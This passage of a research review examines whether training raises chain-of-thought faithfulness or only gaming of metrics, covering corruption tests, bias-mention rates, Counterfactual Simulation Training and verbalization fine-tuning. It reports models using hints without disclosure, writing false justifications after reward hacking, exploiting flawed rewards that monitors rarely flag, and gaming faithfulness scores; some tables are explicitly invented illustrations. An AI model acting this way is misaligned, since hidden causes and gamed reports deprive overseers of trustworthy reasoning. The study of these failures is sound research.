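The difference between a model's answers with and without reasoning can also grow because the answers without reasoning get worse. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right either way, and training reduces its accuracy without reasoning to 50%. Removing the reasoning now changes many more answers, even if the reasoning and the answers given with it are the same as before.

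*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) showed how closely one such metric follows accuracy. The metric is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and a higher share counts as less faithful reasoning. Lanham and colleagues had used it in place of early answering and mistake insertion, which take more compute, when they compared models of different sizes. Bentham and colleagues applied it to three families of open models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

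Weak models complicated the comparison because they often prefer a particular letter. A model that picks "(A)" whatever the question will give the same answer with and without reasoning, so it looks unfaithful when it is merely bad at the task. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the metric by how often the model picks the same letter after the answer options have been shuffled:

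$$\text{normalised unfaithfulness} = \frac{\text{share of answers unchanged by reasoning}}{\text{share of letters unchanged by shuffling}}.$$

Before the correction, the metric had almost no linear relationship with accuracy ($R^2 = 0.025$). Afterwards the relationship was strong ($R^2 = 0.74$), and more accurate models appeared less faithful. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the metric may be a poor measure of faithfulness.

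Part of that relationship follows from the arithmetic. On questions with four options, a model that always picks "(A)" scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25 ÷ 0.25 = 1. A model that always knows the answer without reasoning scores 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, because shuffling leaves the right option under the same letter only a quarter of the time. The corrected metric is therefore highest for models that can answer without reasoning, even if the reasoning they write accurately describes how they would work out the answer.

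A similar pattern appears in newer models. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and recorded how often the answer changed, a rate they call necessity. On medical questions, Claude Opus had 93% accuracy and 2% necessity, while Nemotron-Ultra had 26% accuracy and 73% necessity. Across the 17 combinations of model and task they list for news topics, medicine, common sense and science, the correlation between necessity and accuracy works out to about −0.7. Accuracy doesn't fully explain necessity, though, since two DeepSeek-R1 models had high rates of both on news topics, with about 80% accuracy and about 84% necessity.

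These comparisons between existing models show that a model could raise its score by getting worse at answering without its reasoning, but they don't show that training on a corruption test would cause this. Whether it would count as gaming depends on what training changed. If the model lost its ability to answer directly, its answers really would depend more on its reasoning. If it only learned to answer badly when its reasoning was missing, it could still use a shortcut whenever the reasoning was present. Accuracy without reasoning would fall in both cases, so measuring it before and after training would not distinguish them.

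### A last line written to fit the answer

A model can also depend on the content of its reasoning and still leave out what caused the answer. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with a hint that points to one option. The hint determines every answer, but the model argues for that option without mentioning the hint. Researchers then train the model so that its answers change when they cut off the end of its reasoning.

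| Measurement on the 1,000 questions (invented) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the reasoning short changes the answer | 100 | 900 |
| Removing the hint changes the answer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The reasoning mentions the hint | 0 | 0 |

Before training, the model usually took its answer straight from the hint, so cutting off the end of its reasoning made little difference to the answer. After training, it takes its answer from the last line of the reasoning, such as "so the best option is B", and usually picks a different answer if that line is missing. But it still writes that line to match the hint, so the hint still determines the answer.

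Necessity has risen from 10% to 90%, but completeness, which Barez and colleagues define as disclosing all the critical causes of the conclusion, has not improved. If the hints all pointed to correct answers, the average reward under the *Why2Speak* scheme would rise from 1.03 to 1.27, though a reader would find nothing new in the text.

Jia and colleagues' version of completeness would not detect this either. As with the planted total in the triangle problem, the prompt adds no information about the answer once the last line states it. Their measure might even improve, because the hint now influences the answer only through the text rather than directly. For the same reason, blocking the direct route from prompt to answer would not fix this.

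The trained model's answer now follows its written conclusion, so someone could change the answer by editing that conclusion. This gives people more control over the model, but it doesn't tell them why the model reached the conclusion.

Researchers can't reliably catch this behaviour by checking whether the answer depends only on the last line, because honest reasoning can look the same. In a long calculation, the final addition may be the only line that states the answer, and cutting it off may change the model's answer. Planting a hint is a better test, but only for causes that researchers already know about. No clear case of this behaviour has turned up in published training runs, so it remains a hypothetical way for the metric to fail.

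### When a reward for consistent reasoning favours a shortcut

One published training run did favour a shortcut, although its reward measured something different. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter model on counting and spatial questions about images, with geometry problems in some runs. In the runs relevant here, they added text to about 40% of the counting and spatial prompts. The added text was equally likely to be a correct caption, a misleading caption, a correct start to the model's reasoning, or a misleading start. They included correct versions so that the model could not learn to distrust all added text.

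When the reward depended mainly on correct answers, accuracy rose, but the reasoning became increasingly inconsistent with the answer. Zhao and colleagues then gave credit only if the answer was correct and the reasoning was consistent with it, which helped preserve agreement between the two. But when they combined this reward with the added captions and reasoning, training collapsed onto what they call "easy" strategies, such as following the correct captions.

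The model can earn full reward without using the image, which would explain this. If a caption correctly says that the right side of an object faces the camera, the model can repeat the claim in its reasoning and answer accordingly, so that its answer is correct and agrees with its reasoning. A misleading caption is harder to handle because the model has to notice that the caption conflicts with the image and then trust the image, which a reward for agreement between reasoning and answer doesn't teach it to do.

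This is better evidence of a shortcut than *Why2Speak* provides, because training did favour an unintended strategy. It still doesn't clearly show a faithfulness score rising while the answer's cause stays hidden. Zhao and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean only that the reasoning and answer agree, which they distinguish from reflecting the model's actual decision process. A model that follows a caption would earn the reward whether it discloses this or claims to have inspected the image.

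The study also shows a drawback of rewarding sensitivity to mistakes. When Zhao and colleagues started a model's reasoning with a false statement, the open models that kept their accuracy best were also the ones whose reasoning most often disagreed with their answers. They wrote a conclusion based on the false statement, then gave the right answer. Rewarding models for answers that depend on their reasoning would discourage that mismatch, but a model could also earn the reward by following the false statement to a wrong answer. Basu and Chakraborty found a weak sign of the same trade-off in 11 models. Those whose answers depended more on individual steps tended to agree more often when told that their reasoning led to a wrong answer, but the correlation of 0.53 was not statistically significant ($p = 0.09$).

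### What the training methods were tested on

For several years, researchers have tried to make models' answers depend more on their reasoning. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024), for example, trained a small model with an objective meant to increase the causal effect of its reasoning on its answer. The main evaluations of three more recent methods don't include a planted cause of the answer, so they can't rule out that scores improved without the reasoning becoming more faithful.

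*LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) uses a method first released as FRIT. The method replaces one step of a model's reasoning with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject and lets the model continue. Each example's score is the fall in the log-probability of the original answer, so a score of $s$ means the answer has become $e^s$ times less likely. The method discards examples that score below 0.5, where the model typically ignores the fact or corrects itself, and those above 8, where the text is typically incoherent. It then fine-tunes the model on what it wrote after the irrelevant fact, giving more weight to higher-scoring examples.

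In the table below, the baseline is the same model fine-tuned on final answers alone. The truncation score measures the fall in log-probability after removing a step and everything after it.

| Model and task | LIFT's own score (baseline → LIFT) | Truncation score (baseline → LIFT) | Accuracy (baseline → LIFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, arithmetic (GSM8K) | 1.16 → 1.71 | 3.95 → 5.32 | 50% → 41% |
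| Mistral-7B, yes/no questions (StrategyQA) | 0.07 → 0.72 | 0.21 → 0.64 | 77% → 84% |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 0.58 → 1.33 | 3.47 → 4.66 | 90% → 87% |
| Qwen3-8B, yes/no questions | 0.09 → 0.45 | 0.15 → 0.35 | 87% → 91% |

Swaroop and colleagues therefore also measured two scores they hadn't trained on. One was the truncation score, the other replaces a step but keeps the later ones, and both rose. The truncation test involves no irrelevant facts, so the model hadn't just learned to react to those. But all three scores measure whether the answer depends on the text, and a model could do well on all of them by taking its answer from a last line written to match a hint.

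Training the baseline on bare answers may have made it rely less on reasoning, which would exaggerate LIFT's advantage. Swaroop and colleagues report accuracy without reasoning only for the baseline, so we can't tell whether LIFT made the models worse at answering without reasoning. They describe accuracy as preserved, but Mistral's fell by nine percentage points on arithmetic. For the higher-scoring examples, they also add the correct answer after the derailed reasoning. This trains the model to give an answer that doesn't follow from what it has just written, which seems to work against the method's purpose.

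Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, instead alter the logic of a step, for instance by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. If $p$ is the model's distribution over answers given its original reasoning and $p'$ is the distribution given the altered reasoning, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p'),$$

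where $L_{\text{task}}$ penalises wrong answers, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two distributions differ, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on that difference. On GSM8K, the share of correct answers that changed after such an edit was 85.1%, against 22.4% with standard fine-tuning. Accuracy was almost the same, at 80.5% against 81.3%.

In one encouraging example, changing a step to "20 + 8 = 12" leaves a standard model's answer at 12, but the trained model answers 28, the correct sum, so it seems to have done the addition. However, the loss rewards any large difference between the two distributions, so a model could instead learn to recognise a false equation and abandon its original answer.

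Akter and colleagues considered gaming of this kind. On GSM8K, they found scores of 71.3% with a fixed set of edits and 85.1% with edits from a separate model trained to produce them. They label the higher result "genuine faithfulness", but the score measures the same sensitivity that the training increases, so it can't rule out gaming. Their test on kinds of edit absent from training is more informative. The trained models changed 64% to 76% of their answers in that test, so they had learned more than a rule about particular symbols. Akter and colleagues also checked whether answers stayed the same after rewording, which would expose a model that reacts to any disturbance, but neither test would detect the use of a hint that the model didn't disclose.

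Basu and Chakraborty propose the most direct reward for dependence on reasoning steps. Their method removes a random step during training, rewards the model if the answer changes and penalises it if the answer stays the same. They tried it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 200 arithmetic questions. The average reward was −0.141, or −0.129 with an added safety constraint, compared with −0.343 for GRPO with a reward for correctness only. They say this confirms that training can directly increase dependence on individual steps. But they don't report how necessary the steps were after training, and say that this still needs to be measured. The averages also may not be comparable, because the methods reward different things.

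The safety constraint is meant to keep the model dependent on its reasoning during training. It requires the average divergence between the model's answer distributions with and without a given step to stay above −0.05, using the same kind of divergence as Akter and colleagues' loss. This kind of divergence is never negative, so the constraint could not fail. During training, the average divergence was about 0.0000035. Taken at face value, this means that removing a step had almost no effect on the model's answers, even though the reward was supposed to make those steps matter.

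## Training on how often the reasoning admits to a bias or hint

Corruption tests can't reveal a hint that acts through the written reasoning, so some researchers plant cues and train models to admit their influence. The obvious score for this is the bias-mention rate:

$$\text{bias-mention rate} = \frac{\text{answers the cue changed, where the reasoning admits its influence}}{\text{all answers the cue changed}}.$$

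The formula counts only answers that the cue changed, so the rate stays the same if a model's reasoning attributes an answer to the cue when the model would have given that answer anyway.

*Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to test whether a cue changed a model's answer. One removes the cue and checks whether the answer changes, which misses cases where the model happens to pick the same option without it. The other points the cue at a different option and checks whether the answer follows. To decide what counts as an admission, Turpin and colleagues used a language model as the judge and told it to reject responses in which the model reaches its own conclusion and only then notes that the cue agrees.

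### What ordinary training does to the rate

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often a model's reasoning mentions a hint it has used. They added hints to questions, some pointing to the right answer and some to a wrong one. In one version a Stanford professor favoured an option, and in another, fake metadata contained the answer. A third told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there. In cases where the researchers had confirmed that the model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. For the more worrying group of hints, which included unauthorised access, the rate was 41% for Claude but only 19% for DeepSeek-R1.

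Reasoning that omitted the hints was substantially longer on average, so the models were not leaving them out for brevity. *Lie to Me* uses the same types of hints as Chen and colleagues but words them more explicitly. For example, one hint explains in plain English that an automatic grader expects a certain letter, where Chen and colleagues used a snippet of code. More explicit wording may make models more likely both to follow hints and to mention them, so rates from studies with different hints are hard to compare.

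Chen and colleagues also tested whether the rate would rise if they trained Claude on hard maths and coding problems and rewarded only correct results. Chua and Evans (2025) suggest in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that it might, because a model that writes down that a professor favours option C can weigh that against the weak arguments for C, which may help it answer correctly. The rate did rise at first, by 63% on one evaluation and 41% on another relative to its starting level. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 20% on GPQA, a harder set of science questions, despite much more training.

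In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to choose them on more than 99% of prompts, but in over half of the test environments they admitted using the hints less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer. Rewarding answers alone therefore leaves most of the hints' influence undisclosed, which is the argument for rewarding admissions.

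### How the rate can rise without more faithful reasoning

The simplest way for a model to raise the rate is to admit influence every time. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, therefore report the G-mean, which combines recall and specificity:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}.$$

Recall here is the bias-mention rate. Specificity is the share of answers unchanged by the cue for which the reasoning does not falsely claim that the cue had an influence. In practice, Hase and Potts measure both by whether another model can tell from the reasoning that the cue changed the answer.

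| How the model behaves | Recall | Specificity | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never admits influence | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Always admits influence | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Admits influence at random, half the time | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Admits 12% of real influence, with 3% false positives | 12% | 97% | 0.34 |
| Admits 87% of real influence, with 3% false positives | 87% | 97% | 0.92 |

Untrained models often have a G-mean below 0.5 because they rarely admit anything, so a rise from 0.34 to 0.50 could come from the model admitting things at random (third row).

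In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tried to increase admissions through instructions rather than training. He told 11 models to check each question for hints and state any they found. They acknowledged the hint in all 1,969 trials that had one, compared with 20.7% without the instruction. But he also counted an acknowledgement in 68.2% of 220 trials with no hint. That figure is probably too high, because he detected acknowledgements by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", so he would have counted a correct statement like "I notice no hints" as a false positive. The instruction also reduced accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made models follow hints 23.7 points more often.

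A model could also learn a stock sentence for familiar cues, such as "I notice a hint that the answer is C". The sentence would be true whenever the hint mattered, but the model might not write it for a cue it had not seen in training.

A shifted denominator can also raise the rate. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, show that this affects even scores designed to correct for answers the model would have given anyway. Let $p_1$ be how often the model gives the hinted answer with the cue, and $p_0$ how often it does so without the cue. At least a share $R = (p_1 - p_0)/p_1$ of the hinted answers are due to the cue. If a monitor reading the reasoning detects the cue's influence in a share $d$ of all hinted answers, then its detection rate among the answers that the cue really caused lies between

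$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{d + R - 1}{R}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \min\left(1,\ \frac{d}{R}\right).$$

An existing score uses the upper bound. Suppose training makes the model harder to sway, so that $R$ falls from 0.8 to 0.6, while the monitor still detects influence in 40% of hinted answers ($d$). The upper bound rises from 50% to 67%, which raises the score, while the lower bound falls from 25% to zero.

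Fu and colleagues found a similar split in one of their training runs. They trained models to describe how added information, hints and pressure affected their answers, and scores based on both bounds generally rose. But for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on logic questions with planted answers, the upper-bound score rose by 12.45 points while the lower-bound score fell by 6.22. This could be because $R$ fell, or because the monitor raised fewer alarms of every kind, since both scores also reward specificity. We can't tell from the two bounds alone whether the model disclosed more of the cue's real influence.

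Finally, the reasoning can name the wrong cause. Suppose a prompt says that a Stanford professor favours option B, and the model chooses B, writing that it defers to the professor's expertise. Removing the professor's opinion from the prompt changes the answer, so the admission counts towards the bias-mention rate. But if the model would also have chosen B when a passer-by favoured it, the professor's expertise did not sway the model, and the admission still counts in full.

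### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts reward reasoning that lets a reader predict what the model would have answered without the cue. This penalises false admissions as well as omissions. A model may still defer to a professor, as long as its reasoning shows when it does. Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training, repeats five steps for up to six rounds:

1. They add a cue to a multiple-choice question with two options. The cue points to the wrong option 80% of the time. Six kinds of cue appear in training, and they keep another six for testing.
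2. The model answers the question with the cue and again without it.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the cued question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the answer without the cue. If it predicts correctly, the reasoning counts as faithful. The simulator also makes a prediction without seeing the reasoning, to show how much the reasoning helps.
4. When the reasoning fails this test, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence outright, in up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly.
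5. Training makes the faithful version more likely and the failed version less likely.

If $(r^+, y^+)$ is the faithful reasoning with its answer, $(r^-, y^-)$ the unfaithful reasoning with its answer, and $x$ the prompt, the loss for an example is

$$L = -w \log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - 0.4\, w \log\bigl(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\bigr),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The weight $w$ is 5 when the reasoning corrected the simulator's prediction or misled it.

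That weight gives the model an incentive to let cues sway it more often and then admit it. Without the reasoning, the simulator rarely guesses that a cue changed an answer, so reasoning usually gets the higher weight only when the cue did change it. Hase and Potts found that weights above 5 could increase the cue's influence and that lower weights could reduce it. They chose 5 because it kept the influence roughly constant in large models, which also makes a shifted denominator less likely.

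One physics question is about how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive, and a fake code comment marks "four times as much" as correct. Before training, the reasoning from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, just repeats that this is the correct answer. After training, the reasoning works through the physics to find that the force would double, includes the remark that the comment "seems wrong physically", and ends with a stated decision to give the comment's answer anyway.

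The table shows their main results with planted cues and the outcome each one fits best. SNLI is a set of problems about whether one sentence follows from another. Persuading cues favour an option, and dissuading cues mark an option as wrong.

| Test | Outcome of training | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, familiar cues, gpt-oss-120b | Recall 12% → 87%, false positives under 3% | At least a narrow gain |
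| MMLU, unseen persuading cues, gpt-oss-120b | G-mean 81% with rewriting, about 67% with reinforcement learning alone | Narrow gain, wider with rewriting |
| MMLU, familiar persuading cues, Qwen3-235B | G-mean 34% → 72% | At least a narrow gain |
| MMLU, familiar dissuading cues, Qwen3-235B | G-mean 53% → 57% | Close to no gain even on the target |
| From cues to generic changes in the question, or the reverse | No transfer | Narrow gain |

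The improvement on SNLI is real. The same cues were present whether or not they changed the answer, and the reasoning revealed their influence far more often when they did. The simulator's predictions without the reasoning stayed about as accurate as before, so the improvement came from the reasoning. The improvement also carried over to new subjects. After Hase and Potts trained a smaller model on MMLU questions, its G-mean rose from 0.55 to 0.90 on science questions and from 0.25 to 0.72 on medical ones.

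The improvement would be a full gain only if it extended to unfamiliar kinds of cause. The unseen cues differ in wording and form, but they are still pieces of text that favour an option. Dissuading cues, such as a comment that labels an option incorrect, are not much different from these, yet training barely helped with them. The model handled the dissuading examples in its training data perfectly, but on new questions with the same cues its G-mean was only slightly above what random admissions would achieve. Hase and Potts compare this to the difficulty language models have with negation.

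Reinforcement learning without rewriting worked less well, even with the simulator that suited it best. It lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187 on average, while rewriting left it at 133. Hase and Potts suggest that longer reasoning tended to be more faithful and that reinforcement learning strengthened that tendency. The rewritten examples show the extra length was unnecessary, so this looks like a mild case of training reinforcing a trait that merely accompanies the goal.

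They trained separate models on generic variations of a question, such as asking which organisms appear last after a forest fire when the original asked which appear first. With these models, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. On legal and everyday ethical questions, it rose because the model's answers became easier to predict even without the reasoning. This resembles a shifted denominator, since the answers changed but the reasoning became no more useful. On MMLU, the simulator's accuracy fell slightly.

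### Verbalization fine-tuning

Turpin and colleagues expected that reinforcement learning with a flawed reward would teach models to exploit cues despite attempts to prevent it, and they wanted the models to admit it when that happened. Their method, verbalization fine-tuning, is applied before reinforcement learning. They looked for cases where a cue changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer but the reasoning did not mention the cue. Claude 4 Sonnet then made small edits to reasoning that Llama had written when the cue was absent, so that it acknowledged the cue and ended in the cued answer. Llama almost never made such admissions on its own, so Claude wrote nearly all of the ones in the training data.

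They fine-tuned on two kinds of cue, then ran reinforcement learning that rewarded cued wrong answers on 90% of prompts. For comparison, they also tried reinforcement learning alone and bias-augmented consistency training, which teaches a model to ignore cues. The results below are averages over five kinds of cue that appeared only during reinforcement learning. Undisclosed use is the share of all responses that follow the cue without admitting it.

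| Training before reinforcement learning | Bias-mention rate before it | Bias-mention rate after it | Undisclosed use after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% |

The increase from 8% to 43% is fairly good evidence that the model learned more than a stock sentence for each training cue. Its specificity on the unseen cues was 97%, so false reports of influence were rare. Turpin and colleagues acknowledge that the unseen cues are fairly similar to the training cues, so the evidence so far shows only a narrow gain.

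The later increase to 94% is harder to interpret. The reward at that stage depended only on the answer, so it did not directly encourage the model to mention the cue. Turpin and colleagues think fine-tuning made it easier for the model to learn to exploit a cue by discussing it. But as training continued, the model began to say almost every time that the cue had influenced it. Its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, peaked at 77% and then fell to 57%. If recall was about 94% at that point, specificity had fallen to about 20%.

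The admissions also became less informative. Before reinforcement learning, most named both the cued answer and the answer the model would otherwise have given. Afterwards, most were closer to "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C." A model that had learned to game the bias-mention rate would produce roughly the same stock sentence. However, the cue determined nearly every answer by then, so the sentence was almost always true and didn't hide the cause of the answer. The experiment can't show whether the model would have stopped mentioning cues if they had stopped affecting its answers.

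Turpin and colleagues also repeated the experiment, leaving three kinds of cue out of both stages of training. The model still learned to follow them, and its bias-mention rate was 74%, so the admissions did not depend on having practised with each cue. However, the fine-tuned model sometimes admitted to a bias when the prompt contained no cue. In one case, it claimed to be biased towards an option it had considered early. Turpin and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented this bias or was describing a real one.

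Hase and Potts compared their method with verbalization fine-tuning on MMLU, using gpt-oss-120b, and found that theirs raised the G-mean by 27 points while verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5. They ran this comparison themselves, on a different model from the one Turpin and colleagues used, so it may favor their method. But their method has an advantage in principle, because it also trains against reasoning that misleads the simulator, including reasoning that falsely says a bias or hint influenced the answer.

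### The objection that silence about a hint is not unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the bias-mention rate doesn't distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A chain of thought compresses a computation spread across a large network into short prose, so it has to leave things out. Reasoning that omits a hint may still accurately describe the factors it mentions. They argue that the omission doesn't prove the reasoning unfaithful, but they don't claim that all reasoning is faithful.

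They support this with three kinds of evidence. The first comes from other tests of reasoning that didn't mention the hint. Replacing this reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% with one model. This shows that the answer often depended on the reasoning, but not that the reasoning included why the model favoured that answer.

For the second, they drew 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses would mention the hint. If $n$ responses switched to the hinted answer and $c$ of those mentioned the hint, the estimate for one question is

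$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With the hint from a professor, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses mentioned the hint reached almost 0.9 at $k = 16$ for Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. It stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models tested. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the increase as evidence that the model often uses the hint without having room to mention it. But a model that mentions the hint in 13% of responses at random would also reach 0.9 with 16 attempts, because $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$. For hints in metadata or formatting, the figure barely rose in the small models. Zaman and Srivastava consider this evidence against random variation, but very low mention rates would also keep the figure nearly flat.

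These estimates also depend on a weak judge. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time overall, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava reached the same conclusions when they repeated some of their other tests on reasoning that contained no words from the hint, but they did not apply this check to the repeated sampling.

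Their third argument is the most interesting. Let $x$ be the question without the hint and $x_h$ the question with it, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning the model writes for each. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the hint's direct and indirect effects are

$$\text{direct} = E[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)], \qquad \text{indirect} = E[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)].$$

The indirect effect was measured by giving each model the reasoning it wrote under the hint, but with the hint removed from the question. The reasoning made the hinted answer more likely in all three small models, even when it never mentioned the hint. It therefore helped produce the answer and was not purely post-hoc.

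This is a good argument against measuring faithfulness by the bias-mention rate alone. But incomplete reasoning is still a serious problem when it omits what changed the answer. The argument is less reassuring to someone who reads the reasoning to find out why the model answered as it did, since GPT-3.5's oil-spill argument could also have a large indirect effect.

The objection matters for training on mentions because a method that penalises every chain of thought without a mention also penalises accurate descriptions of other factors, and could teach the model to prioritise the planted cue over them. Zaman and Srivastava warn that the bias-mention rate may encourage developers to optimise for mentions instead of faithful reasoning. They prefer more general objectives that reward models for revealing real-world influences. Counterfactual Simulation Training partly avoids the problem, because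 reasoning can pass its test without naming the cue if it makes the model's other answer predictable. But its rewriting step, which accounts for much of its success, brings back explicit mentions.

### Whether a trained admission reports the cause

A model that admits to using a cue might have learned to detect when the cue changes its answer, or it might have learned to write a certain sentence when certain text appears in the prompt. Both raise the bias-mention rate, and a high G-mean doesn't always show which one the model learned.

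Suppose a model adopts the rule "admit influence whenever my answer matches the cue". Take 1,000 questions with two options, 800 with cues towards the wrong option and 200 with cues towards the right one, and a model that answers 90% correctly without cues. It would give the cued option anyway on 80 of the first group and 180 of the second, or 260 in total. If the cues change another 160 answers, which is the 16% that Hase and Potts report for their unseen cues on MMLU, the rule produces these results:

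| | Cue changed the answer | Cue did not change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning admits influence | 160 | 260 |
| Reasoning does not admit influence | 0 | 580 |

The rule has 100% recall and 69% specificity, for a G-mean of 83%. That is slightly higher than the 81% that Counterfactual Simulation Training reached on unseen cues, so the 81% alone doesn't show that the model could tell when a cue had changed its answer. The SNLI result is much stronger evidence, because the same rule would have produced far more than 3% false positives there. A fifth of the cues pointed to the right answer, which the model would usually have chosen anyway. The most useful comparison is therefore among answers that match the cue. If the model has learned to report the cause, it should often admit to using the cue when removing it changes the answer, and rarely when removing it doesn't.

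Hase and Potts also ran a version in which the original question contained no cue and the model had to describe in advance how one would affect its answer. At test time, the model in effect guessed which cue to discuss, and a wrong guess didn't help the simulator. Hase and Potts conclude that the training works less well when a model can't tell which features it needs to explain. The result also suggests that, at least in this version, the model had learned a list of cues to discuss.

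Training might also change how the model reaches its answer, so that the admission accurately describes a new process. In the physics example, the trained model works out its own answer, decides to follow the comment, and then switches. That decision may now cause the switch, even if the untrained model never made such a decision. Someone could test this by replacing the decision with "I will ignore the comment" and checking whether the answer returns to "twice as much". If it does, the admission helped produce the answer. Otherwise, the comment is still affecting the answer by another route, and the admission doesn't cause the switch.

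A harder test would use a cause that is not in the prompt. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that when a cue is in the prompt, a monitor can succeed just by matching it to a mention in the reasoning. They instead trained models with flawed rewards that favoured, for example, exceeding a word limit stated in the prompt or preferring one company's model when judging responses. The prompt didn't reveal what the reward favoured, and the monitor flagged only 18% of the responses that exploited the reward. These models had not been trained to make admissions, so the result doesn't show that such training would fail. Yan and Hewitt also had some success training models to describe their reward. In this setting, a model that had learned to report what drives its answers should still do so, but one that had only learned to comment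 on hints would find none in the prompt.

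## Whether improvement on one faithfulness metric carries over to others

Researchers can also check a gain by scoring the trained model on metrics not used in its training. If all the metrics reflect the same underlying faithfulness, more faithful reasoning should raise every score, but the other scores should not change if the model has only learned to do better on one test.

Suppose a model's score on metric $j$ is

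$$M_j = a_j F + b_j S + e_j,$$

where $F$ is faithfulness, $S$ is some other property that affects several metrics, and $e_j$ affects only metric $j$. Training on metric 1 might raise $F$, $S$ or $e_1$. A rise in $e_1$ leaves the other scores unchanged, while a rise in either $F$ or $S$ can lift several scores at once. Gains that carry over therefore count against gaming that works on a single test, but they don't show that the reasoning became more faithful.

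### Disagreement about the same text

The metrics often disagree even when models haven't been trained on them. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) compared eight existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks. For Llama 2 7B on problems about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. The 65% comes from a test of explanations written after the answer. For chains of thought alone, the range was almost as wide, from 1% on a test with planted suggestions to 58% on a test that inserts mistakes into the reasoning.

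GPT-2, an older and weaker model, shows how this can happen. Its answers hardly ever changed, however the experimenters altered the text. So on the same problems, it scored 0% on early answering, mistake insertion and filler tokens, where a changed answer counts as faithful, and 100% on paraphrasing, where an unchanged answer does.

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that all these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They also propose CC-SHAP, which compares how much each word of the prompt contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the reasoning. CC-SHAP reflects the model's internal workings more closely, but they classify it as a self-consistency measure too.

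More recent comparisons also found that faithfulness metrics disagree. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two metrics gave opposite results for 48% of explanations of commonsense questions, averaged over four models, which is close to the 50% expected from two coin flips.

Disagreement between metrics doesn't show which one is wrong. To find out, Zaman and Srivastava (*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, 2025) created cases where they knew which explanation was faithful. They edited one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Asked whether Paris is the capital, both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful only for the first copy, so a good metric should score it above the London explanation for that copy.

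None of the seven metrics beat the 50% accuracy expected by chance for every model and task. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, but it was significantly better than chance in only five of eight comparisons. On a fact-checking task, the filler-token test scored the faithful explanation higher 82% of the time with one model and 28% of the time with another. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that early answering sometimes measures a model's confusion at unnatural, cut-off text. Some of the failures may also come from the model edits, because on one of the four tasks the edited models usually assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a lower probability than the unfaithful one.

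In their later work on hints, Zaman and Srivastava applied another test to reasoning that left out the hint. This test makes the model unlearn the knowledge in a reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. With Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts they could assess passed. Gemma-3-4B did better on filler tokens and worse on unlearning. The two tests partly cover different responses, because the unlearning test can only be used when the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning.

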